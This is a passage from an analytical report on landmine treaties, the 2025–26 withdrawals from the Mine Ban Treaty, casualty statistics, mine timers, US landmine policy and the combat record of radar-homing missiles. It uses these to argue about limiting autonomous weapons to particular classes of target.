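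The history of the text favours the functional reading. The 1996 protocol, in the copy held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, defines anti-personnel mines as those "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. That would let a maker argue that a mine with two uses is primarily for vehicles. The 1997 treaty drops "primarily", but a government could still use the phrase "as opposed to a person" to argue that a mine is meant for vehicles, and the treaty has no court or inspectorate to settle such disputes routinely. Testing a mine with weights would show whether a person could set it off, but establishing its purpose would require the design files and some trust in whoever wrote them.

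For autonomous weapons, this suggests defining target-class limits by what the sensor accepts as a target. An "anti-vehicle" label on a drone's data sheet would do little to limit its targets if its classifier also accepted a person on a bicycle.

### Stockpiles, clearance and use

Members did best at destroying their stocks. By late 2025, according to ICBL-CMC, 94 members had finished, destroying more than 55 million anti-personnel mines between them. Destroying stocks is better evidence of commitment than a signature because the state gives up an asset, though much of the total comes from governments' own reports.

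Greece and Ukraine missed their four-year deadlines to destroy their stockpiled mines, which fell in 2008 and 2010. Greece has recently made progress. Anadolu, the Turkish state news agency, reported in December 2025 that Greece had destroyed over 81,000 mines in five months and sent more than 260,000 to Croatia for destruction, with more to follow in 2026 and 2027. Both countries were widely known to be late for well over a decade, but that did not make them hurry. The treaty gives members no real means of forcing a late country to act.

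Clearing mined land has gone more slowly. Members have ten years to finish, and until they do they must mark, monitor and fence the land to the 1996 protocol's standards or better. Of the 32 members with a current deadline, 26 had been at work for 20 years or more by late 2025, and only five countries had finished since 2014. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the mine-clearing charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), reports that Croatia finished in 2026 and that 95% of the land cleared worldwide in 2025 lay in member states. Some of that share reflects where donors send their money, since the treaty lets members ask each other for help.

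Member governments have largely obeyed the mine treaty's most important rule, the ban on using mines. ICBL-CMC found new use between mid-2024 and October 2025 by the forces of only one of the treaty's then 166 members, Ukraine, and of four governments outside it (Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia). Thailand also accused Cambodia, another member, of using mines, which Cambodia denied. The treaty has had less effect on rebels and other armed groups, which used anti-personnel mines in ten member states over the same period, often ones they had built themselves.

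The Thai accusation shows how such claims can be checked. In July 2025 three Thai soldiers on a routine patrol near the Cambodian border stepped on a mine. Thailand's foreign ministry said the mine had been laid recently and that investigators had identified it as a type Thailand neither used nor stocked. Thai forces later recovered 18 anti-personnel mines from a position that Cambodian soldiers had held, two of them in the ground. This evidence comes from one side in a border conflict and doesn't settle who laid the mines. But a neutral expert could examine a mine's fragments, type and location, whereas an operator's approval of a drone strike, or the lack of it, may leave no such evidence.

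Campaigners do most of the routine checking. ICBL-CMC says its Monitor is neither a technical verification system nor a formal inspection regime. Its researchers compare governments' yearly reports with public information and don't go into war zones. This method works fairly well for stockpiles and for mines that injure people, but less well for unpublicized use at the front. That may be why ICBL-CMC could report increasing indications of Ukrainian use but not its scale.

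The treaty's compliance record also looks better because the states with the strongest military reasons to want mines mostly stayed out. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea told the UN General Assembly in 2024 that they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their security needs. Many of the states that joined were giving up a weapon they hardly expected to use, so their compliance is weak evidence that a state under threat would comply. The treaty still has some influence beyond its members. In December 2024, 173 states voted for the annual resolution supporting it, 14 abstained, and only Russia voted against.

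MAG (2026) credits the mine treaty with inspiring the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which covers bombs, shells and rockets that scatter smaller explosives over an area. Singapore, which is outside the mine treaty, objects to both. It argues that a "blanket ban" on either weapon may be counterproductive because states have a right to acquire arms for legitimate self-defence.

### Five withdrawals

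In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending the alliance's eastern flank. Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, saying that Finland faced no immediate military threat but that leaving would let it prepare more flexibly for changes in its security environment.

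A withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect six months after notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, an Arms Control Association article, Abramson (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making anti-personnel mines again.

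Other governments and organisations criticised the decision. The UN Secretary-General said he was "gravely concerned". The president of the ICRC rejected the idea that mines could be "safe" and pointed to the treaty's success in reducing civilian casualties. At least 22 member states expressed concern, including Germany, the United Kingdom and Norway. Abramson describes a milder response at the members' annual meeting in December 2025. Some delegations acknowledged the security fears of the departing states, and in the final report the members expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

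Membership has otherwise been stable. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined around the time the five left, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports a total of 162 members.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war can't complete a withdrawal until the war ends. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. Under a draft law, the suspension would last until the end of the war with Russia. The draft relied on a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that allows a state to suspend some treaties after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine argued that it had joined the mine ban relying on the security assurances Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States gave it in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, and that Russia's invasion had destroyed that basis.

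ICBL-CMC answers that the Vienna rule does not apply during armed conflict, and that war was the circumstance the treaty's drafters had foreseen. The second argument is stronger, because members promised not to use these mines under any circumstances and could make no reservations. If members could suspend the treaty when invaded, it would bind them only when they had little use for mines. At the December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, the other members affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation".

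Their legal position is sound, but it has had no visible effect on Ukraine's conduct. Russia is outside the treaty and has used mines against Ukraine on a large scale, and the United States supplied Ukraine with anti-personnel mines in late 2024. A state in Ukraine's position could expect little from a rule that only its own side had accepted. The 1907 Hague convention dealt with this problem by releasing every party once a non-party joined the war, and it never strictly applied. The 1997 treaty binds its members even when they fight a non-member, and one member is now openly not observing it.

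### A badly drawn rule or a changed threat?

The five governments gave the threat as their reason, and the timing partly supports them. The treaty's text had not changed, and all five had voted for the yearly UN resolution supporting it. In October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in a statement urging every state to join the treaty without delay. Less than six months later the Finnish government announced that it would leave. Objections to the wording can hardly explain so quick a change.

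A changed threat does not fully explain the withdrawals. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the armed forces of three of the five withdrawing states considered anti-personnel mines and saw no need for them. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in June 2022 that they did not see the mines as a critical and necessary capability. Latvia's military commander said in January 2024 that mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry and heavily armed units, and that watching minefields day and night would take many people in peacetime. In December 2024 Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that an assessment had found no current need to withdraw. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty and criticised the withdrawals.

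Politicians may have been responding to other pressures, such as the wish to deter Russia visibly or act together with their neighbours. The armies may also have changed their minds for good reasons. Finland finished a government review in March 2025 but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell.

The 1997 mine treaty has no middle option, which probably made leaving it more attractive. The 1996 protocol allows a state to lay long-lived mines along its own border if it fences, marks and monitors them. The 1997 treaty's simple ban is easy to check, but a member that wants a fenced border minefield has to give up the whole treaty.

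The other is the exit clause. A member can't leave during a war, so a government that thinks it might want mines in one has to give notice at least six months before the fighting starts. Finland said it faced no immediate threat, which under this clause was a reason to leave while it still could. The clause was meant to stop armies from abandoning the rule when it mattered most, but it has probably encouraged some governments to abandon it earlier. Ukraine's case suggests that preventing withdrawal does not guarantee compliance.

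The exits also indicate that the burdensome part of the rule was its ban on weapons that strike people without a soldier triggering them. All five states could already lay anti-vehicle mines and fire charges at people on command, so by leaving they gained only the right to use such weapons. A treaty that banned autonomous weapons from targeting people would forbid much the same thing, and would probably come under the same pressure from states that expect to defend a long border with few soldiers.

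## How mines select their victims, and mines returned to human command

The five departing states may now go back to using mines that explode under whoever steps on them. Such mines have lain armed in dozens of countries, some for decades, with nobody reviewing what sets them off. They are the longest trial so far of target profiles without human control, and casualty counts roughly show the results.

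### Fuses as target profiles

Some fuses respond to pressure on a plate, and others to a pull on a tripwire, which a soldier, a goat or a falling branch can cause. Magnetic fuses respond to the change in the earth's magnetic field when a large piece of steel moves past, and acoustic fuses respond to sound, usually from an engine or a propeller. These readings make up the target profile, and none of them depends on whether a person is a soldier or whether a vehicle belongs to an army.

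Weight is a fairly good way to tell a vehicle from a person on foot. An adult with a heavy pack weighs perhaps 120 kg, and a family car puts about 300 kg or more on each wheel, so the 150 kg that Article 36 gives as an indicative threshold for anti-vehicle mines falls between them. But a runner's foot briefly presses down with two or three times the runner's weight, so an 80 kg adult sprinting across a road could exceed 150 kg.

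A weight threshold can't separate a tank from a bus. A 60-tonne tank rests on roughly six square metres of track, so it presses on the ground with about one kilogram per square centimetre. A bus weighs perhaps a fifth as much, but its few tyres press with about seven kilograms per square centimetre. On these averages, a small plate bears more load under the bus than under the tank, so raising the threshold to spare buses might spare tanks first. A tractor's soft tyres press about as hard as the tank's tracks.

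A magnetic fuse has a similar difficulty, because a lorry close by can produce the same reading as a tank further off. Sound carries more information, since engines differ in pitch and rhythm, and a fuse that compares several frequencies can sometimes tell one type of engine from another. Designers can also require two or three kinds of reading at once, with the same trade-off as Jacques's paired munitions. But a bus has weight, steel and a diesel engine, so it would pass all three checks unless the acoustic one could tell its engine from a tank's.

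### A narrow class under water

Sound is most useful for selecting targets at sea, where vessels of different kinds have very different machinery. The US Navy's Mk 60 CAPTOR, one of Canning's precedents, released a torpedo at submarines and ignored surface ships. Almost every submarine is military by nature, unlike vehicles on a road. Attacking only submarines spares the liners, tankers and fishing boats that a contact mine hits by mistake. The submarines that the navy did not want to sink would mostly have been its own, its allies' or a neutral country's, and it could keep its own and its allies' submarines away from the mine.

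Where a navy laid the mine still mattered a great deal. Suppose the mine mistook one surface ship in 1,000 for a submarine. In a remote stretch of ocean where 20 ships passed in a month, the chance of a wrong release would be about 2%. Under a shipping lane with 1,000 ships a month, the navy would have to expect one wrong release. Canning's example shows that a navy was willing to rely on the distinction between submarines and ships, but not how often the mine drew it correctly. Measuring that would take trials against many types of ship, at many distances and in different seas.

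### Who gets hurt

Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to MAG's summary of *Landmine Monitor 2026*. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news report, gives at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured; the researchers presumably did not learn whether the remaining few dozen survived. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties, and half of those civilians were children, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

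These totals include shells, grenades and bombs that failed to explode when used. We have to separate the devices by type to learn anything about fuses, and ICBL-CMC's figures for 2024 allow this.

| Device | Casualties in 2024 | Share of all | Of them, known to be children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-made anti-personnel mines | 1,540 | 25% | 238 |
| Anti-vehicle mines | 157 | 3% | 8 |
| Improvised mines | 2,077 | 33% | 283 |
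| Mines of unspecified type | 761 | 12% | 142 |
| Cluster munition remnants | 58 | 1% | 22 |
| Other unexploded or abandoned ordnance | 1,431 | 23% | 945 |
| Unidentified | 255 | 4% | 63 |

More than half of the child casualties in 2024 came from leftover shells and similar objects, which have no working target profile and which children often pick up out of curiosity. Factory-made anti-personnel mines injured or killed far fewer children. The large share of children among the victims is a strong argument for clearing old battlefields, but weaker evidence about weapons whose fuses determine whom they hit.

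Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused about ten times as many recorded casualties as anti-vehicle mines. Even if every mine of unspecified type had been an anti-vehicle mine, anti-vehicle mines would account for 918 casualties, compared with 1,540 for factory-made anti-personnel mines. This fits the idea that limiting mines to vehicles spares people on foot, who are probably most of the people who cross mined land. But the casualty data do not include the number of mines of each kind in the ground, and the ratio could also be ten to one if armies had laid ten times as many anti-personnel mines. One anti-vehicle mine can also injure everybody in a minibus, so counting explosions instead of victims would give a different ratio.

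Anti-vehicle mines are the closest example in use of a weapon limited to one class of target, with no human review and usually no time limit. In 2024, 42 years after Argentina and Britain fought in the Falkland Islands, a bomb disposal team there found and destroyed a live anti-vehicle mine, according to press reports that ICBL-CMC cites. The islands had been officially free of mines since 2020. For most of those 42 years, any vehicle that drove over the mine would have belonged to a civilian or a peacetime garrison.

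Improvised mines, most of which armed groups build themselves, cause the most casualties and fit the two classes badly. ICBL-CMC counts any home-made bomb that its victim sets off as an improvised mine. It believes a person can set off most of them, which would make those banned anti-personnel mines whatever the builder meant to hit. But investigators usually can't tell from the wreckage how sensitive a fuse was. Rules based on a weight threshold do little to constrain builders who make fuses from whatever is at hand.

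Improvised mines caused about as many casualties in 2024 as in 2020, while recorded casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines rose from 439 to 1,540, the highest figure since 2011. Most of that rise came after 2022, as government forces in Myanmar increased their use of mines.

Myanmar and Syria had the most casualties in 2025, for different reasons. In Myanmar, the army and the militias fighting it both lay mines, and almost two-thirds of the country's townships now have some contamination. Recorded casualties there rose from 545 in 2022 to 2,029 in 2024, then fell to 1,891 in 2025. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, after the Assad government fell in December 2024 and large numbers of people went home, where more of them came into contact with explosives left from the war. The UN's humanitarian office counted 463 casualties there between that month and the end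 of February. In the model's terms, the number of non-targets met went up while the false match rate stayed the same.

### What the count misses

ICBL-CMC collects its figures from national authorities, press reports and ACLED, a database of violent events in conflicts. The first figures for a year are incomplete. In June, ICBL-CMC's researchers released the Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026), which covered 40 countries, and warned that later data would change the numbers. Many countries at war have no working system for recording casualties, so a death in a remote area may never be recorded. ICBL-CMC separately counts people hurt during a cluster munition attack itself, and it has no substantial data on families who lose a breadwinner.

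Details are often missing even for recorded casualties. For 2024, the researchers could not establish the age of 2,208 people, over a third of the total. ICBL-CMC wrote in 2025 that children had made up over 40% of civilian casualties since 1999, but a year later ABC News took a figure of 36% from the new edition. One more year could not move a 25-year average that far, so either the researchers revised the earlier data or changed their method, or one of the figures is wrong.

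Soldiers are probably the largest gap in the casualty counts. ICBL-CMC recorded 593 military casualties worldwide in 2024, including rebels and militia members, even though Russia and Ukraine were fighting that year across some of the most heavily mined land in the world. ICBL-CMC's total for Ukraine was 293, and the UN human rights office counted 283 in its reporting on the protection of civilians. ICBL-CMC takes the close match as a sign that every available count relies on the same limited information. The match also suggests that the 293 include very few soldiers, since armies at war rarely publish their losses.

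If so, the number of civilian victims is a minimum, but the civilian share is too high. If the 2024 count had missed 5,000 soldiers and nobody else, for example, civilians would make up 48% of the casualties instead of 86%. Even an accurate share would not be a false match rate, because armies lay mines mainly to stop or divert the enemy, and a minefield that the enemy drives around has served its purpose without injuring anyone. Soldiers also have maps, detectors and engineers, which returning farmers lack.

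### Timers and their failures

A working timer would prevent many of the casualties in Syria but few of those in Myanmar, where both sides keep laying new mines. American rules rely on timers more than on any other limit. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) committed US forces to use only mines that self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup feature that deactivates them if that fails. Some were to self-destruct after two or 48 hours.

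How much this helps depends on how often the timer fails. The 1996 protocol to the CCW tolerates one failure in ten after 30 days and one live mine in a thousand after 120 days. Mine-days, the number of live mines multiplied by the days they stay live, are a convenient measure of exposure. A thousand mines without timers add up to 365,000 mine-days in a year. A thousand mines that only just meet the protocol add up to about 39,000:

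> 1,000 × 30 + 100 × 90 + 1 × 245 = 39,245

In the worst case, where all 100 failed mines stay live until day 120, the reduction is 89% in the first year. From the second year it is a thousandfold, because one mine is left instead of a thousand.

For mines with short timers, such as those advertised as lasting two hours, exposure depends much more on the failure rate than on the timer setting. If the same mines had 48-hour timers and the same failure rates, the total would be about 14,000 mine-days. The timer would be 15 times shorter, but exposure would fall by less than two-thirds, and 86% of what remained would come from mines that should no longer be live.

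According to The Washington Times (2020), Pentagon officials put the chance that an American anti-personnel mine would still be active after its set time at 6 in a million. At that rate, failures would add almost nothing to the exposure, even for the shortest timers. But to show by testing alone that the rate is below 6 in a million, with 95% confidence, engineers would have to test about 500,000 mines without a failure. The figure more likely comes from multiplying the chance that the timer fails by the chance that the backup also fails.

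As with a weapon and its reviewer, multiplying the failure rates of a mine's timer and its backup is correct only if the two fail independently. If the timer fails once in 1,000 mines and the backup fails 6 times in 1,000, the product is 6 in a million. But if a tenth of the timer failures come from damage that also disables the backup, perhaps from a hard landing, the combined rate is about 105 in a million, some 18 times as high. The best check would be to count the live mines that clearance teams find after the deadline in places where an army has scattered them.

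Even a perfect timer does not protect people who cross the minefield before it expires. A mine that deactivates without exploding also leaves an explosive charge in the ground, which someone must still clear and which a child may pick up.

### American policy since 2014

The United States has never joined the mine treaty, and presidents have reversed the country's own rules on mines three times since 2014. In June of that year the Obama administration announced that the country would stop producing and acquiring anti-personnel mines, and in September that it would use them only on the Korean Peninsula, according to the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*. The military's leaders accepted this with some reluctance. The office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, still called mines a valuable tool, according to the law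 and policy site Just Security, and the government asked the Defense Department to simulate how it could manage without them. The administration also disclosed that American forces had used only one such munition since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002.

In January 2020 the Trump administration cancelled that policy. The White House argued that the restrictions could put American forces "at a severe disadvantage". The new rules had no geographic limit and let the commanders of US operations in each region approve mines "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". A Defense Department official said that "war is exceptional" when asked what would count as exceptional.

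The Biden administration opened a review of the policy in April 2021. During the review, Janes, the defence publisher, quoted a Pentagon response that mines let troops shape an enemy's movement and that withholding them "irresponsibly risks American lives". In June 2022 the administration restored the policy restricting the mines to Korea, which the Associated Press, in The Columbian, described as bringing American policy closer to the treaty. The United States again promised not to develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines. In November 2024 the same administration agreed to send such mines to Ukraine, and it approved a second delivery twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the transfers seemed to reverse an export moratorium dating from 1992.

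The latest change came on 2 December 2025, when the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced that the president had rescinded the Biden policy. The department gave officials 90 days to recommend a new policy without geographic limits. An interim policy that largely repeats the 2020 text applies until the secretary signs the new one. According to FCNL, a Quaker lobby group that campaigns against mines, the United States has no ban on using anti-personnel mines.

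The 2020 policy required the services to keep destroying the long-lived mines left in their inactive stockpiles. Under the 2025 interim policy, they destroy only mines that don't work or are unsafe. The department still promises not to use long-lived mines, but it will keep some that it could use if a later secretary withdrew that promise.

The Obama and Biden rules limited which mines American forces could use and where, while the Trump rules limit how long a mine may stay live. The time limit is broader than the mine treaty in one respect, because it covers every American mine, including anti-vehicle mines, which treaty members may lay even if they stay live for decades. There is almost no evidence on how civilians would fare under either set of American rules, because American forces used mines so rarely between 1991 and 2014. The policy reversals mostly reflect how much each administration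 thought its commanders would need mines.

### A switch or a trigger

Both Trump policies also let the services buy area denial systems (weapons that keep an enemy out of a piece of ground) that a soldier can switch on by remote control against "an imminent or probable threat" and switch off when the threat subsides. This would return some of the decision to a person, but much less than a weapon whose operator fires each charge would.

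With a switch, the soldier decides when the mines are active, but the fuse still determines who gets hurt. This can greatly reduce exposure. If a commander switches on a thousand mines for six hours in a month, they add up to 250 mine-days instead of 30,000. But the catch rate stays at zero unless someone also watches the ground and can switch the mines off in time. With a trigger, a sensor or tripwire only alerts the soldier, who looks and then decides whether to fire. This puts a human in the loop, who could let a family walk past.

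The mine treaty bans a minefield that a person's touch sets off, but allows a charge that a soldier fires. A system that offered both modes would be hard to classify because the hardware would be the same in each, so an inspector would need a record of the setting at the time. A commander would be most tempted to let a tripwire fire the charge when too many people were crossing for the operators to handle, which is also when the soldier's judgement would have stopped the most wrong strikes.

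Either design lowers the risk to civilians and also lets commanders send their own troops through the obstacle, counter-attack across it, or withdraw without leaving a live minefield behind. But commanders then depend on the link between the soldier and the munitions. If the munitions switch off when the link fails, the obstacle may disappear in the middle of an attack, and if they switch on, they become ordinary mines that nobody can stop.

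Operator-controlled mines also need more people. The Department of War values mines partly because they delay and channel an enemy "with reduced manpower requirements". If one operator can watch 500 metres of ground and works an eight-hour shift, a ten-kilometre front would need 60 operators a day, not counting replacements for the sick or wounded. An unattended minefield needs no operators, but the 1996 protocol requires monitoring of long-lived anti-personnel mines, which also takes people, as Latvia's commander pointed out in 2024.

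The protocol exempts mines with timers from the duty, which removes most of that burden. An army that already relies on 30-day mines therefore gives up the most when it switches to mines that a soldier must trigger. That may be why both Trump policies require timers but leave remotely controlled systems optional, stating that the services "may evaluate" them and acquire them "where feasible and affordable".

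## The combat record of munitions that home on radar

A bus can set off a mine meant for a tank. A radar is easier to distinguish from other objects because it must transmit to work, and its signal follows a pattern that engineers chose. Munitions that home on these signals therefore show how well limiting a weapon to one class of target works when the sensor is good.

SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) identified only four models of loitering munition in service that could find, track and attack targets in complete autonomy, all of them Israeli. Their users seemed to reserve that mode for attacks on air defences and to prefer an operator in the loop against armoured vehicles. Whether a person had to take part therefore depended on the kind of target, much as Canning had proposed.

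Munitions that home on radar are attractive because their target profile excludes people without needing software to recognise them. Pedestrians, family cars and houses transmit no radar signal, so they give the munition nothing to home on.

### How a munition finds a radar

A passive receiver in the munition's nose detects radar signals without emitting any. It compares the signal arriving at several small antennas to find the direction of the source, and the munition steers that way. The receiver can detect a radar from much further away than the radar can detect the munition, because a one-way signal weakens with the square of the distance, while the echo a radar relies on weakens with the fourth power. Doubling the distance reduces the signal at the receiver to a quarter and the echo at the radar to a sixteenth.

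Radars differ in frequency, pulse length, pulse rate and how their beams sweep the sky. People load a library of known signals before launch, and the munition accepts a transmission that matches an entry closely enough. The library and that tolerance make up the target profile.

Crews can use such a profile in three ways. They can fire at one radar that their aircraft has detected, often because that radar is tracking them. They can send a missile towards a place where they expect a radar, and the missile searches for signals on the way. Or they can launch a munition that circles over an area and attacks the source of any matching signal that appears.

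In the best-documented cases, crews fired the American AGM-88 HARM (High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile) at a radar they had detected, whereas the Harpy circles and searches for one. A HARM used this way is close to an ordinary guided missile, because the crew has picked the target. But its seeker homes on whatever matching signal it receives after launch, which may come from somewhere else.

The two designs also differ in how long they search. A missile at twice the speed of sound covers 65 km in under two minutes. IAI lists the Harpy's endurance as nine hours, about 270 times as long, which in the model gives it far more chances to encounter a non-target.

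### Two American radars

During the 1991 Gulf War, an American F-4G Wild Weasel, an aircraft that specialised in attacking air defences, fired a HARM that damaged the tail of an American B-52 bomber. According to The War Zone's *The Time A F-4G Wild Weasel’s Anti-Radiation Missile Blew Apart A B-52’s Tail*, the missile's seeker locked onto the radar that aimed the bomber's tail gun. Others blame the bomber's missile-warning system, which also used radar. The War Zone's view is that a real threat probably existed and that the unusual geometry of the engagement caused the accident, though some people claim that the F-4G crew mistook the bomber for a threat from the start. The bomber reached an airfield near Jeddah but did not fly again in that war. Ground crews there could conclude only that ground fire was highly unlikely to have caused the damage, according to We Are The Mighty's *Why the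 B-52 Bomber no longer activates its tail guns*.

If The War Zone is right, the crew chose a proper target and the seeker switched to another. A passive receiver measures direction much better than distance, so it can't easily tell a transmitter on the ground from one in the air in the same direction.

The second case involved a Patriot, the American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 50 km south of Najaf, and the pilot fired a HARM that damaged the radar. US Central Command gave this account in an Associated Press report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL. An official said in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) that nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

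The day before, a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. Central Command called the two incidents "separate and distinct" but was considering "procedural changes", according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. The Air Force insisted that the pilot had not known the radar was American. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes another F-16 pilot, who was unapologetic: "Those guys were locking us up on a regular basis."

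The Patriot radar was a military radar tracking an aircraft, so the limit on the weapon's targets allowed the strike. The person in the loop approved it because the pilot seems to have had little to go on except the signal that the missile would follow. The model predicts a low catch rate when the reviewer and the weapon share a sensor. This is an extreme case, because the pilot had only seconds to decide and perhaps had the Tornado in mind.

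Designers could program the missile to ignore signals from friendly radars, but that works only while the two sides use different equipment. Russia and Ukraine have both used the Soviet-designed S-300 air defence system, whose radars send much the same signal whoever owns them. Telling them apart requires information about each side's positions, which comes from maps and radio calls rather than from the seeker.

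### Two residential buildings

On 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a HARM wrecked a house in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of Bulgaria, about 65 km beyond the Yugoslav border. Bulgaria was not a party to the war, and no one was hurt. A NATO spokesman said in CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* that a NATO jet had fired the missile in self-defence after a Yugoslav radar locked onto it. The crew then switched off the radar, and the missile "strayed from its target".

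NATO had an interest in an explanation that cleared its pilot, but this one fits the geography. The radar was near the Bulgarian border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb*, so a missile that lost its signal while flying east could easily leave Yugoslavia. Bulgaria's interior minister said the country would sue the pilot for the damage, although the pilot had targeted a military radar and could not have selected the house that was hit.

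The Sofia missile was one of several that landed in Bulgaria. In a written answer that June, a British minister told Parliament that six had fallen there since the start of the conflict (Hansard, 1999). NATO had admitted firing five of them in error, and the sixth was believed to be Yugoslav. The minister did not give their types, so we can't add the other four NATO missiles to the record of radar-homing weapons.

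A HARM also hit a five-storey apartment building in the eastern Ukrainian city of Kramatorsk on 26 September 2022. It exploded on the top floor and injured three civilians, according to The EurAsian Times' *US-Supplied AGM-88 Air-Launched HARM Missile Goes Off Track*. The New York Times traced the fragments to an American-made AGM-88B. In an article reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the newspaper reported that American officials saw no sign that Russian forces had captured or used any of these missiles, so Ukraine probably fired it. Ukrainian forces were then fighting to retake Lyman, about 30 km away. The Times could not establish whether the missile had missed its target and kept flying or had malfunctioned, and it is also unclear how the crew launched it.

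### Missiles that match nothing

Neither building transmitted a radar signal, so a false match does not explain either strike, unless the Kramatorsk missile malfunctioned in some unusual way. The earlier model leaves such accidents out, because it assumes that a weapon strikes only what fits its profile. A fast missile can't stop in the air when its signal disappears. Something like this has to be added to the wrong strikes:

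> stray hits = missiles fired × share that lose their target × chance that a stray lands on something protected

Any missile that flies on after losing its signal is more likely to hit a protected building near towns than in a thinly settled desert. In a hypothetical case, a force fires 1,000 missiles and 200 lose their targets. If each stray has a 0.5% chance of hitting a protected building, as it might in the desert, the force should expect one such hit. If the chance is 5%, as it might be near towns, the force should expect ten.

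Narrowing the library does not reduce strays and may even produce more, since a stricter seeker will lose signals that a looser one would have kept. A looser seeker finds something else to follow, which is probably how the B-52 was hit. Commanders can reduce strays by limiting where and in which direction they fire, rather than what the missile may target.

Switching off also protects the radar, so a crew that sees or merely suspects an incoming missile can stop transmitting and survive. The attacker still benefits, because a silent radar can't guide missiles at aircraft, but only until the crew switches it back on. Switching off is the obvious choice for the defender, but the people who live beyond the radar bear the risk.

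### Why there is no error rate

Four known cases over three decades are not enough to establish how often these missiles hit the wrong target. For the 1991 war, there is a rough total to compare with the single hit on the B-52. F-4Gs flew 3,942 sorties, fired 1,000 missiles at targets on the ground and destroyed 200 Iraqi sites, according to the official history that The EurAsian Times' *‘Slayer’ Of B-52 Bombers, How US F-4G Fighters Evaded Barrage* cites. One known wrong strike in 1,000 missiles is a rate of 0.1%. Even if the count were complete, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, at 95% confidence, because the estimate rests on a single event.

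The count is almost certainly incomplete. Ground staff examined the bomber's tail after its crew came home, the Bulgarian government complained publicly about the wrecked house, and journalists collected the fragments in Kramatorsk. A missile that fell on a shed in southern Iraq would probably have gone unrecorded. The F-4Gs fired about five missiles for every site they destroyed. Some of the others will have hit a site that was already damaged, or struck a radar without destroying it, and some must have landed where nobody looked. The total of 1,000 may also include missiles that did not home on radar.

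More fundamentally, computing a false match rate would require a count of the friendly and civil radars that each seeker detected and rejected, so dividing by the number of missiles gives the wrong figure. Nobody on the ground could collect that count, and a missile destroys its own record when it explodes. An air force could estimate the rate on a test range by playing recorded signals to a seeker, but the estimate would depend on which recordings it chose.

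### Civil radars

Airports, weather services and merchant ships also use radars, some in the same frequency bands as military ones. A target profile based only on frequency band would include those civil radars. However, none of the four cases involved a civil radar, so the combat record does not support this worry so far. Pulse patterns probably distinguish most civil radars from military ones, and a missile that flies for two minutes towards a radar tracking an aircraft has little chance of encountering a civil one.

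The Harpy can search for hours. It flies to its loitering area and looks for radar signatures in frequency bands that people specified beforehand, according to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023). The newer Harpy NG has a seeker that detects a wider range of frequencies, according to *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023). IAI widened the range because air defences had become more advanced. The wider range helps against new radars, but the munition also encounters more kinds of signal that it has to reject.

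Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, a radar-homing munition, could encounter civilian radars in combat. Some analysts call it a near-copy of the Harpy, though its developers say the resemblance is coincidental. Taiwan planned to have 104 of them by 2025. Promotional material shows the munition attacking what looks like a Chinese aircraft carrier group, and the seas around Taiwan are busy with merchant ships that carry navigation radars.

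If the library wrongly accepted one ship's radar in 1,000 and a munition detected the radars of 50 ships, the chance of at least one false match would be about 5%. The risks from launching 20 munitions would be correlated, because all of them would detect the same ships and use the same library. Most of the time none would make a false match, but occasionally several might dive on the same freighter.

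### What is public about the Harpy

The Harpy is the clearest case of a weapon that is limited to a narrow class of targets and needs no human approval to attack, so its combat record should be the best evidence for the target-class limit. Very little of that record is public. IAI advertises "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" without naming a war or giving a date or a number. It also claims over 40 years of field experience, which would put the Harpy in the field by 1985, but SIPRI dates the development of the first loitering weapons to the late 1980s and early 1990s. Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey have bought or used the Harpy. Bode and Watts write that it remains unclear whether any force has used systems like it in autonomous mode.

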